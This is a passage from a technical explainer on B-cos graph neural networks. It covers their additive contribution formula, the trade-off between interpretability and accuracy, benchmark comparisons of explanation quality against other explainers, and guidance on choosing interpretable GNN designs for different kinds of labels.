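The last factor restores the sign. The output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, and a higher $B$ makes this stricter. An input with a cosine of 0.9 produces 1.8 times the output of an input of the same length with a cosine of 0.5 when $B = 1$, 3.2 times when $B = 2$ and 5.8 times when $B = 3$.

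The same transform can be written as

$$f(x) = |\cos\theta|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}\cdot x$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector of length 1. For any given input, this is an ordinary weighted sum whose weights have shrunk by a known factor. Stacking such layers and adding up neighbours' vectors preserves the property, so the model's score for class $c$ is

$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} W_{c,ik}(G)\;x_{ik}$$

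Each term is the contribution of feature $k$ of node $i$, and a node's terms sum to its score. The weights $W$ depend on the graph, but one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute them. The design has no selector and uses the usual training loss.

The exponent $B$ controls the balance between the model's interpretability and its flexibility. At $B = 1$ the layers are linear, which is too simple for most of the tasks. Raising $B$ to 2 increased F1 on NCI1 from 58 to 70 and ROC AUC on OGBG-MolHIV from 75 to 79. Raising it further lowered both scores slightly but increased the explanation AUC on artificial data from about 95 to nearly 100. The trade-off begins at about 2, the value Groß and colleagues chose. At that value, the model was still less accurate than an ordinary GIN on both sets of real molecules.

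The explanations were tested by comparing the model's highest-scoring nodes with those in the known explanation. If the known explanation has $k$ nodes, the Jaccard score takes the model's top $k$ and divides the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either. For example, if a motif has five nodes and the model's top five include four of them, the score is 4/6, or 67%. One of the data sets, Di-Halo-Benzene, contains molecules with two halogen atoms attached to a benzene ring. The label depends on the halogen and the positions of the two atoms on the ring.

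The comparison includes Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that gradually changes the features from zero to their real values and adds up the model's response to each feature along the way. Each cell gives the Jaccard score and the explanation AUC for nodes, both in per cent, followed by the time per graph in milliseconds.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Di-Halo-Benzene | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|
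| GNNExplainer | 57 / 82 / 291 | 36 / 69 / 316 | 34 / 64 / 327 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54 / 89 / 61 | 83 / 98 / 71 | 63 / 92 / 78 |
| GSAT | 57 / 80 / 0.4 | 48 / 86 / 0.4 | 61 / 86 / 0.7 |
| B-cos | 84 / 96 / 0.6 | 96 / 99 / 1.2 | 91 / 99 / 0.9 |

B-cos had the best explanations on all three data sets. It was 60 to 100 times as fast as Integrated Gradients and roughly 270 to 470 times as fast as GNNExplainer. GSAT was slightly faster than B-cos because it needs no backward pass.

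The reported lead over GSAT is probably too large. Groß and colleagues measured an explanation AUC of 80 for GSAT on BA-2Motifs, while Miao and colleagues measured 98.7. Some of the difference arises because Miao and colleagues scored edges instead of nodes, but Groß and colleagues also used default settings for the selector.

MNIST-75sp is an easy test for a method that uses node features. The known explanation consists of the patches with nonzero pixels, and brightness is one of the node features, so ranking the patches by brightness alone would score 100%. B-cos and Integrated Gradients multiply by feature values, which may give them an advantage here. The result on Di-Halo-Benzene is more convincing because the label depends on both atom type and structure.

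The design must add up neighbours' vectors, which rules out PNA because it uses their maximum and standard deviation. Groß and colleagues consider the design suitable for classification but not yet for predicting continuous quantities. It also gives no contributions for bonds, even when the input includes bond features.

### Why an exact sum can be hard to read

The B-cos contributions add up exactly to the model's score, so they can't leave out anything the model used. But the scores of ordinary ReLU networks can be broken down in a similar way, and few people would call them interpretable. Groß and colleagues argue that B-cos weights are more meaningful because training forces them to line up with the inputs that matter. That makes the contributions more likely to highlight a motif, but it doesn't make every sum understandable.

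An input's contribution can differ from the effect of removing that input. Suppose a single B-cos neuron has $B = 2$, weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and two inputs that are both 1. The output is 1.39, and the contributions are 0.79 and 0.59. Setting the second input to 0 lowers the output to 0.64, a drop of 0.75, which is larger than that input's contribution of 0.59. The first input's contribution also falls from 0.79 to 0.64, although that input has not changed. Similarly, the contribution of a nitrogen in a molecule can depend on the oxygens next to it. The sum gives each atom a number, but it does not show that the atoms matter as a group.

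The number of terms is another difficulty, since an MNIST-75sp graph with 75 patches and four features per patch has 300. Groß and colleagues suggest showing the smallest set of nodes whose contributions reach a chosen share of the total, but positive and negative terms can cancel. If three atoms contribute 6, 5 and −10, the total is 1, and the first atom accounts for 600% of it. A user who saw only that atom would miss how close the decision was. It is safer to show the largest positive and negative contributions and the sum of the rest.

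Absence is as awkward for a sum as it is for a subgraph, because a missing nitro group has no term of its own.

### Matching the design to the label

The linear rule is the easiest design to try, so it makes sense to start there. The table is organized by what is known or suspected about the label. It leaves out graph kernel networks (which compare parts of the input with small learned graphs) and prototype networks because *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* found that researchers had done very little to evaluate the explanations these networks produce.

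| What the label depends on | Design to try | What the user sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small motif being present | Subgraph-selection model | The motif | The model may not have used it, so it needs testing |
| A count or a comparison of counts | Linear rule on summed features | An inequality | Ignores the edges |
| A motif and a count together | Dual-Channel GNN | A subgraph and an inequality | The selector keeps its faults |
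| A pattern being absent, or a condition on every node | Linear rule on a purpose-built feature, such as the number of isolated nodes | An inequality | Someone has to think of the feature |
| Many separate effects that add up, including for continuous quantities | GNAN | A curve for each feature and one for distance | Misses arrangements of features, and hundreds of curves are unreadable |
| The arrangement of many nodes, in a classification task | B-cos GNN | A contribution from every node | Some loss of accuracy on real molecules, and long sums |
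| None of these, or all of them lose too much accuracy | Opaque GNN with a post-hoc explainer | An approximate explanation | The explanation may be wrong about the model |
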